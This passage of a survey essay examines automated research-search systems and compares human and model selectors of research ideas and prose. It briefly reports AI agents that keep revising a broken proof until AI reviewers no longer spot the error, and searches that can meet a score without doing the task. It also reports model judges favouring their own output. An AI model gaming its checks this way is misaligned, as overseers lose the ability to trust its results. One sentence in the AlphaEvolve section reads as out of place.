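Suppose the task is to predict house prices and AIDE is set to write three drafts. The first draft has an error of 0.20, the second crashes because of a misspelled column name, and the third has an error of 0.16. AIDE repairs the second draft, which then has an error of 0.15 and becomes the best. One change to it brings the error down to 0.14. The next change raises it to 0.17, so AIDE goes back to the 0.14 version and tries a different change. It will probably never return to the first draft, even if two or three changes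 would have made it the best.

Because AIDE makes only one change per step, it is clear what caused a gain or a loss. AIDE also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the whole history, which keeps the prompt small.

Jiang and colleagues first tested AIDE on 16 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. With GPT-4 Turbo, it beat 51% of the human competitors on average. H2O, a conventional tool that automatically tries standard models, beat 35%, and a person using ChatGPT beat 41%. Both were weak baselines, because H2O had ten minutes per competition and the person stopped at the first valid submission. Across all 63 competitions in Weco's collection, AIDE beat 48% of competitors, usually for less than $1.50 in model fees.

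OpenAI ran a larger test, MLE-bench, on 75 Kaggle competitions. With GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of them, about twice the 4.4% of another agent, OpenHands. Switching AIDE to OpenAI's o1-preview nearly doubled its rate, to 16.9%.

On an easier subset, o1-preview won medals in 7.6% of competitions without AIDE and 36.4% with it. The comparison doesn't include separate attempts using the same total compute, so it's hard to tell how much the tree added beyond more tries. Running AIDE six times per competition nearly doubled its medals, so a single tree missed good solutions that a fresh start could find.

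METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested AIDE on seven AI research tasks. AIDE outscored human experts within a six-hour limit because it could run more experiments, but the experts overtook it when they had more time. Jiang and colleagues said AIDE fell behind because it always chooses the current best program to work on, so its search can get stuck there.

### Google's system for scientific software

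Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a rule that is less greedy. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), can rewrite any program in the tree at any time. It adapts the selection rule of MCTS, giving each program this score:

score = rank + c · (1/T) · √N / (1 + V)

Rank is the program's standing among all the programs so far, T is the number of programs, and V is 1 plus the number of programs descended from this one. N is the sum of V over the whole tree. Using ranks instead of raw scores lets one value of c work for tasks with different units, and the researchers settled on c = 1.

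Suppose ranks run from 0 to 1, the tree has 100 programs and N is 1,000. The best program has 29 descendants, so its V is 30 and it scores 1.01. A new program with no descendants gets a bonus of about 0.16, so ERA will choose it over the best program if its rank is above roughly 0.85. AIDE would instead keep improving the best program.

Aygün and colleagues tuned ERA on Kaggle competitions, where they report that it beat both AIDE and the best of 1,000 separate attempts. They then used it on scientific problems, including how to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories without mistaking differences between laboratories for differences between cells. When given summaries of nine published methods, ERA improved on eight. Its best version scored 14% higher than the best published method, largely because it joined two existing methods, a step that first appeared in attempt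 429.

The researchers then had ERA try 87 variants, including every pairing of 11 base methods. Forty of the variants beat every method on the public leaderboard. Among the pairings, 29 of 55 did so, compared with 1 of 12 ideas from AI co-scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses.

In a retrospective test on the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States had an average error of 26, compared with 29 for the official forecast, which combines the work of many expert teams. ERA also produced 14 other forecasting methods that beat the official one, but that comparison covered only three weeks of forecasts.

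A 2026 revision of the paper compares ERA with best-of-n sampling using five language models on two tasks. ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons, although in two of those its lead was smaller than the usual variation between runs. The paper gives 1,000 as the number of best-of-n attempts in one place and describes searches of 128 programs in another, so the budgets may not have been equal. Both methods were scored on the validation data, which the search was optimizing for.

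### AlphaEvolve, the evolutionary variant

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a population of programs instead of a tree. A language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user typically writes, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

If the search always altered the best program, the population would soon fill with near copies of it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve mostly apart. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program can survive even when a longer one scores higher.

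The best-known results concern matrix multiplication, where using fewer multiplications of numbers makes a method faster. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14. For two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, it needed 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Strassen's 1969 method twice. The score is reliable here because a computer can check that the method is correct, and the number of multiplications is exactly what mathematicians want to reduce.

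Most problems don't come with a score this good. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) is a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. They spent months finding the constraints that would lead it to valid solutions, and many of those constraints became apparent only once they saw results. The purpose also changed along the way when janus used Loom, but the experts revised the problem and its scoring instead of picking branches.

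The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### The AI Scientist-v2 and its workshop paper

ERA and AlphaEvolve produce programs, while Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 also writes a research paper about its experiments. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: a first working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time. Each stage is a tree search, and its best node becomes the root of the next stage's tree.

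Each node holds an experiment's code, results and plots. The system marks a node as faulty if the code crashes or if a model that can read images finds a problem with the plots, such as missing labels. It usually expands the most promising working node and sometimes tries to repair a faulty one. The experiments are actually run, but the choice of the most promising node again depends on a language model's judgment of the measurements, the course of training and the plots.

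The researchers submitted three papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for acceptance, and they withdrew it under a prior agreement with the organisers. They describe the three manuscripts as fully autonomous, and no person edited the code, results or text. But people made several choices around the runs:

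1. The system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme.
2. The researchers changed its instructions to favour practical applications and got about 20 more.
3. They picked three of the roughly 40 ideas.
4. They ran the whole system several times on each idea.
5. They read the finished manuscripts and submitted the best one for each idea.

There are 9,880 ways to pick three ideas from 40, so the third step alone provides 13.3 bits of selection. The paper doesn't give the number of runs per idea, but with four runs each, the last step would add 6 bits.

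Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. That is a fair use of selection, and they disclosed it, but "one of three" isn't the system's success rate, which would have to count every manuscript.

When the researchers inspected the accepted paper's code, they found that about 57% of the test data might also have been in the training data, which could make the paper's results unreliable. The two reviews they published don't mention this. The researchers judged the paper good enough for a workshop, where they put typical acceptance rates at 60% to 80%, but not for a main conference.

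### Autoresearch and its branches

In 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small project in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes, so about 100 can run overnight, and is scored by how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. According to the announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the agent saves each improvement on a single branch in git, the standard tool for storing versions of code. A person edits a separate file of instructions for the agent.

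This has no tree. In *Evo*, the developer abtom called it "a greedy hill climb on a single branch" and built a version in which several agents work in parallel from any saved point and read about one another's failures. abtom had not yet benchmarked that version when it was released.

Weco now sells AIDE's search as "Production-Grade Autoresearch". The user names the code, a command that tests it, and the number to raise or lower. Users can also change the instructions during a run, and in a review mode they can approve a program or replace it with their own before the search continues. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) describes an earlier viewer from AIDE's developers that displays the tree and shows each program when a user clicks its node. Most of this would be familiar to Loom users, who chose branches themselves in the viewer instead of watching a program choose.

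### Ancestry

Jiang and colleagues present AIDE as part of automated machine learning, which searches over models and settings. They do not cite Loom, Reynolds and McDonell, or Tree of Thoughts. Yamada and colleagues credit AIDE and research on open-endedness for their tree search. Open-endedness research studies how a search without a fixed goal can collect varied intermediate results to build on.

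Aygün and colleagues say that AlphaZero inspired their selection rule. They also draw on genetic programming, which has evolved programs through random changes for decades. They group AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier system in which a language model proposed programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. Evo builds on autoresearch.

Loom and other steering tools don't appear in any of these accounts. JD-P's weave-agent, which does descend from Loom, was also writing and testing code in 2024, but AIDE was already public when JD-P published its specification. The program-search systems other than autoresearch have documented origins elsewhere, so they count as independent developments. The origins of autoresearch aren't clearly documented.

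### What people still chose

| System | Problem and score | Ideas to try | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | The user | The model | The best score |
| ERA | The researchers | The model, plus published methods the researchers selected | The best score |
| AlphaEvolve | The user, often with many revisions | The model, from a starting program the user supplies | The best scores, which people may then study |
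| AI Scientist-v2 | The researchers set the theme, and a model judged experiments | The model, from which the researchers picked three | The researchers picked one manuscript per idea |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy or the user | The agent, following a person's instructions | The best score |

People chose the problem in every case. When the score was a reliable measurement, they could leave the rest of the selection to the program. The AI Scientist-v2 had no reliable measure of a paper's quality, so its developers read the manuscripts themselves.

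ERA's ideas had more human input than the table shows. Advice in the prompt on how to win Kaggle competitions improved its results substantially. The researchers also filtered the ideas that other AI systems proposed for ERA and removed one. Aygün and colleagues disclose this and present ERA as a tool that searches through ideas supplied to it.

### When the score misleads

A search that runs hundreds of programs on the same validation data will favour those that happen to suit it. Suppose 1,000 programs would each classify 80% of new examples correctly, and the validation set has 10,000 examples. Each program's measured accuracy then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The best of 1,000 independent results lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winner appears to be 81.3% accurate but still gets 80% on new data. The gap would be smaller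 if the programs made similar mistakes, because their results wouldn't be independent.

This is reward overoptimization, except that the search optimizes a measurement instead of a learned score. The usual protection is to keep some data out of the search. ERA optimized its single-cell programs on one dataset and reported results on others, and its main COVID-19 forecasts were for weeks after the data it had used to choose a model. Its Kaggle results are less reliable because they use the public leaderboard. Jiang and colleagues preferred Kaggle's private leaderboard, which is harder for competitors to tune their programs to.

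The search can also find a way to score well without doing the task. One of Weco's examples asks for a faster program but requires its output to stay nearly the same. Without that condition, a program that skipped most of the calculation would count as a success. Karpathy keeps the evaluation code in a file that the agent isn't supposed to edit, which rules out the crudest kind of cheating.

Even an accurate measurement may cover too short a time. Autoresearch evaluates every change after five minutes, so it would reject a design that learns slowly at first but does better after a day. A person would have to extend the time limit for the search to keep such a design.

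### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions whose answers no program could score. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference, and had the papers' own authors grade the agents' work. They decided against peer review because they thought it too random, and because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the accepted ones.

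One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access for each question. People extended the deadline by a day, fixed a bug in the software around the agent, and asked for clearer writing.

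The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one grader called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

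Another AI model reviewed the agents' drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Although they could have started again with a fresh copy of the model, without the failed attempts in its context, they rarely did. The researchers found no significant cheating. The agents had begun with more impressive claims and gave them up when experiments contradicted them.

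A second run on the detector question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, ended much the same way. It did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. These caveats matter more for predictions about future systems than for the two rejections, since the graders mainly complained about missing evidence and faulty reasoning.

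Neither agent ran a tree search like AIDE's or ERA's, so the test doesn't show how such a search would have performed. A rule like ERA's would have sent the agents back to their abandoned ideas. But the rule would also have needed a score that distinguished promising failures from hopeless ones, and the AI reviewer rejected every draft. Kirgis and colleagues had no good paper to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewer was recognising poor work or would have rejected any paper.

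## 2024 to 2026: how people and automatic selectors compare

Evaluating a selector such as Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer requires comparing its choices with another selector's from the same candidates.

### A test that would settle the question

Suppose a model writes eight continuations for each of 200 opening texts. A person and a program each pick one of the eight for every text, and judges who don't know who made which pick compare the two. A third selector should pick at random. If the judges like its picks as much as the others', the candidates were too alike, or the judges too inconsistent, for the test to show anything.

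It is harder to give people and programs the same budget. A person takes about eight minutes to read eight 250-word continuations, while a program takes seconds and could read far more for the same money. Suppose the person's judgement has a correlation of 0.7 with quality and the program's has 0.5. Choosing from the same eight candidates, the person gains 1.00 standard deviations of quality and the program 0.71. With 64 candidates, the program gains 1.17, so it ends up with better text than the person even though its judgement is worse.

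The software for such a test exists. *textile*, a Loom-type writing tool by deepfates, lets a person choose which branch to continue. In its "Auto-loom" mode, the model chooses instead, for up to 25 rounds.

Most studies that come near this test offer only two candidates at a time and report how often the selector picks the better one. Guessing gets 50%. If score and quality are jointly normal, as in the earlier calculation for best-of-n, the differences between two random candidates have the same correlation ρ as the scores themselves. The chance that both differences point the same way is:

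accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This converts accuracy on pairs into the expected gain from a larger choice, in standard deviations of quality:

| Pairs judged correctly | Correlation with quality | Gain from choosing among 8 | Gain from choosing among 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53.9% | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 66% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.76 |

The conversion is only a rough guide, because the pairs in published tests are seldom random draws from one model's output.

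### Picking the better research idea

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same benchmarks, so each pair had a known winner. A selector read summaries of both ideas, without the results, and predicted which had done better.

Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs from language processing, five to a pair, spending about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raised accuracy to 60.0%. The automatic system, which combined GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs with a program that searched earlier papers, was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

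The system got only seven more pairs right than the vote and two more than the best experts, though Wen and colleagues call this a large margin. Its 77% accuracy on all 1,585 test pairs is stronger evidence that it had learned something. Untuned models, including OpenAI's o3, stayed near chance even with the same search program. Feng and colleagues had also found that training on the task mattered more than general ability.

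The scoring was also stricter for the program than for the experts. The experts judged each pair once, but the program had to judge it twice, with the order swapped, and an inconsistent answer counted as wrong. A program that answered at random would score 25% under this rule.

Papers usually report that their new method won, so the program might have learned to pick whichever idea sounded newer. Wen and colleagues measured its accuracy separately on pairs where the newer idea had won and pairs where it hadn't, and found little difference. The program was also right 63.6% of the time on a set of unpublished ideas, which it can't have seen.

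*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) proposes making such predictions before anyone runs an experiment. After similar training, a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 20.13% to 77.1%. The initial score is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, probably because of a rule like Wen's for inconsistent answers.

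There is no established correct choice between two full research reports, so researchers can only measure how often judges agree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written reports. The model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The uncertainty range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no closer to the experts than they are to one another. The experts' low agreement also makes it hard to say whether they or the model chose the better report.

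A program can also learn from a whole field's behaviour. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge research ideas. It then served as the reward model for a program that proposes ideas. Citations measure attention as well as merit, so selecting strongly for high scores could favour fashionable topics.

A selector can only choose among the ideas it is given. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the work that human researchers went on to pursue. The models matched those ideas at only 18% of the human level. They covered the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know the source rated the AI proposals furthest behind human work on expected success. The AI proposals that matched no human paper did worst, so the models hadn't found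 good ideas that people had overlooked. The comparison favours people somewhat, because authors and reviewers had already selected the published papers.

People were better than language models at predicting how real teaching cases turned out. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts were right 57% to 64% of the time and language models 46% to 58%. Only one model reached the range of the weaker experts. The experts mostly mistook failures for short-term successes, while the models confused short-term with long-term success. Because they made different mistakes, combining their predictions might be more accurate than using either alone.

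### Picking the better piece of writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs written by a model and then edited by professional writers. Some versions learned to pick the edited paragraph over the original, some learned to predict each paragraph's quality score from 1 to 10, and some learned both. An editing model then wrote several revisions of a draft, and the reward model chose among them.

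Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. If the writers' choices measure quality, 66% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the model's scores and quality, and using the model to choose among eight revisions would raise quality by about 0.69 standard deviations. None of these selectors comes near the accuracy of about 90% that Chen and colleagues found tree search needed to be worthwhile.

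Models without this training barely beat guessing on a collection of 4,729 judgements about writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports much the same for pairs matched in grammar, accuracy and length, so that only taste separated them. Ordinary reward models chose correctly 52.7% of the time and untuned language models 53.9%. Using a selector that weak to choose among 64 stories improves quality less than using a perfect selector to choose between two.

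Whether people or automatic selectors choose better also depends on who judges the choices. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7% of the time when the models had only been prompted, while lay readers did so 44.0% of the time. Lay readers valued flow and clarity, while experts looked for precise observations about characters. After the models were fine-tuned on high-quality books, both groups preferred the AI text, experts 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. A selector trained on lay readers' preferences could therefore win or lose the same test depending on the judges.

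### Biases of model judges

A model judge choosing between human and AI text may favour the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues give an example in which a model preferred its own paragraph to one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature.

*LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts' rankings of literature reviews with an automatic judge's. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judge would pick the human draft about once in 280,000 comparisons. The judge was better at checking whether a review covered the expected papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'.

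A language model acting as a judge can also favour its own answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and several language models compared the same pairs of answers, with the sources hidden. The model judges generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best but not on the order of the rest, and they reported more lopsided wins. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that it ranked about 60% of pairs of systems in the opposite order from the specialists, a Kendall's tau of −0.2. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

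Self-preference should do less harm in ordinary best-of-n sampling, where one model writes all the candidates, than in systems like Land's puzzle solver, which pools answers from several models. Agreement about the best system is enough for a selector that keeps only the winner, but beam search also depends on the lower ranks.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and their choice can depend on which answer comes first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders and calling it a tie if the verdict flips. To reduce the length bias, it suggests telling the judge to penalise padding, or cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. Cutting works badly for stories because it may remove an ending the story needs. These remedies don't correct a preference for AI prose, which the judge would show in either order and at any length.

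### When a person and a program decide together

A person can also work with the program instead of competing with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

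On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines two opposite effects. Combining a person with an AI beat either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same method applied to pictures of birds, the AI got 73%, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

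They also found that the combination did worse than the better of the two when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but did better when people produced open-ended content (g = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

Loom involves both kinds of task. Choosing one of eight branches is a decision among fixed options, but the operator is also creating a story, and the choices determine its direction as well as its quality. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work benefits because people supply the insight and the AI can supply the routine detail, which describes Loom fairly well. However, only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their gain (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

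Most of these experiments used systems older than today's language models. If models have since overtaken people at more tasks and the pattern holds, a person with the final say would now make results worse more often.

### Choosing among assumptions

People may also choose among branches to work out what they think. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) built trees for this purpose in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*. Each branch is an assumption or a way of framing the question, whereas in Loom it is a sampled continuation. For "Should we fear death?", the user might first choose whether to analyse the concept of death or start from the experience of facing it. Further choices lead to an answer.

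AI agents wrote the trees in advance and checked them for problems such as missing options. One expert in each field helped set the standards. The philosophy trees averaged 60 decisions and the poetry trees 464. Ye and colleagues cite Loom as an earlier interface whose tree was called a multiverse, but they took the idea from statistics, where a multiverse analysis repeats a study with every defensible way of handling the data.

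They tested the trees on 15 students, five in each field:

| Field | Ordinary method, always first | With the tree | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | Developed a position with ChatGPT and wrote a short essay | Explored a tree on the same question and revised the essay | One reversed their answer, one restructured the essay, two changed a definition or conclusion, and one added open questions |
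| AI alignment | Ranked four replies to a difficult request, then described the ideal reply | Marked paths as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, then revised the description | Two changed their ideal reply, two kept a refusal but added to it, and one added three factors to consider |
| Poetry | Gathered material for a poem with ChatGPT | Gathered material from the finished poems in a tree | Four said they had learned something about poetry, and none had from ChatGPT |

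One alignment student found that a single early assumption had spoiled every reply below it and asked to mark them all as bad at once, which Loom users would recognise as pruning. Another student changed their mind twice about a request to polish an essay praising colonialism, then returned to their original refusal.

Some students disliked the trees. One philosophy student worried about losing the original question, and a poetry student felt that the system was pushing ideas into their head. Another poet wanted to ban the second person, but the system accepted no instructions after the theme, whereas a Loom user could have typed a few words.

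Every student used the ordinary method first, so the extra time alone may have caused some of the revisions. A control group that spent the same time on a second ChatGPT session could have tested this. No outside judges compared the essays, so the study can't show that they improved. Four of the five poets learned something, but with so few participants, the share of poets in general who would could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The study does show that people who had finished working with a chatbot could still find assumptions they hadn't noticed, and its transcripts suggest what to fix before a larger trial.

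### A workbench that ran alone

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google tool that lets a mathematician steer research. The mathematician agrees on a question and goals with a coordinating agent, which starts several lines of work in parallel. AI reviewers have to approve the report on each line, and the mathematician can step in at any time.

Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. One line of work produced a proof, and an AI reviewer found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy very clever, and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The reviewer was right that the first proof was wrong, but a program that kept only approved proofs would have discarded the best candidate.

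The system's best-known result involved no such help. It solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%) in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. For this test, Google's researchers used a mode that skips the opening conversation, sets solving the problem as the only goal, and accepts no human input after the question. Epoch's staff entered the problems, and the system had up to 48 hours for each. The human input was therefore the problem statement and the system's design.

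So a tool built for steering also worked autonomously, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had solved only 19%. But the comparison doesn't show how much the branching and reviewing helped, because the system also had its own tools and no token limit, while Epoch normally caps tokens. Zheng and colleagues also didn't test a mathematician steering the system on the same problems, which would show what the person adds.

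The 48% was a record in May 2026, but it didn't last. Epoch published a corrected set of problems in June, and in September QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of them.

Zheng and colleagues also describe how the automatic reviewers fail. An agent that can't repair an argument sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers no longer detect the mistake, a form of reward overoptimization in which the reviewers' judgment is the score. At other times the agents and reviewers never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. Early users learned to recognise this and trusted the output less.

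### Which selector suits which task

When a program can check the answer, people have little reason to choose among finished candidates, because the program is faster and, if the check is sound, at least as reliable. People's time is better spent choosing the problem, as in most automated research, and examining the candidates that failed, since a pass-or-fail check rejects Lackenby's nearly correct proof just as it rejects a worthless one.

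Automatic scores only partly measure the quality of research ideas and ordinary prose. In the one small test that compared them, a model trained to judge research ideas chose between two ideas at least as well as experts did. For prose, a trained model agrees with experienced writers about two thirds of the time. Models without such training shouldn't make these choices. It is sensible to have a trained scorer cut a large pool to a handful and a person choose from those. The person should also read a few rejected candidates at random, since otherwise a scorer that gives low scores to human prose, or to anything unusual, will determine what they see.

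The test described at the start fails for open-ended work whose aim shifts. Outside judges can say which of two paragraphs is better written, but only the writer knows which one the story needed, and the writer would recognise their own pick. The writer could judge fairly between two programs' picks, but that wouldn't compare the programs with the writer.
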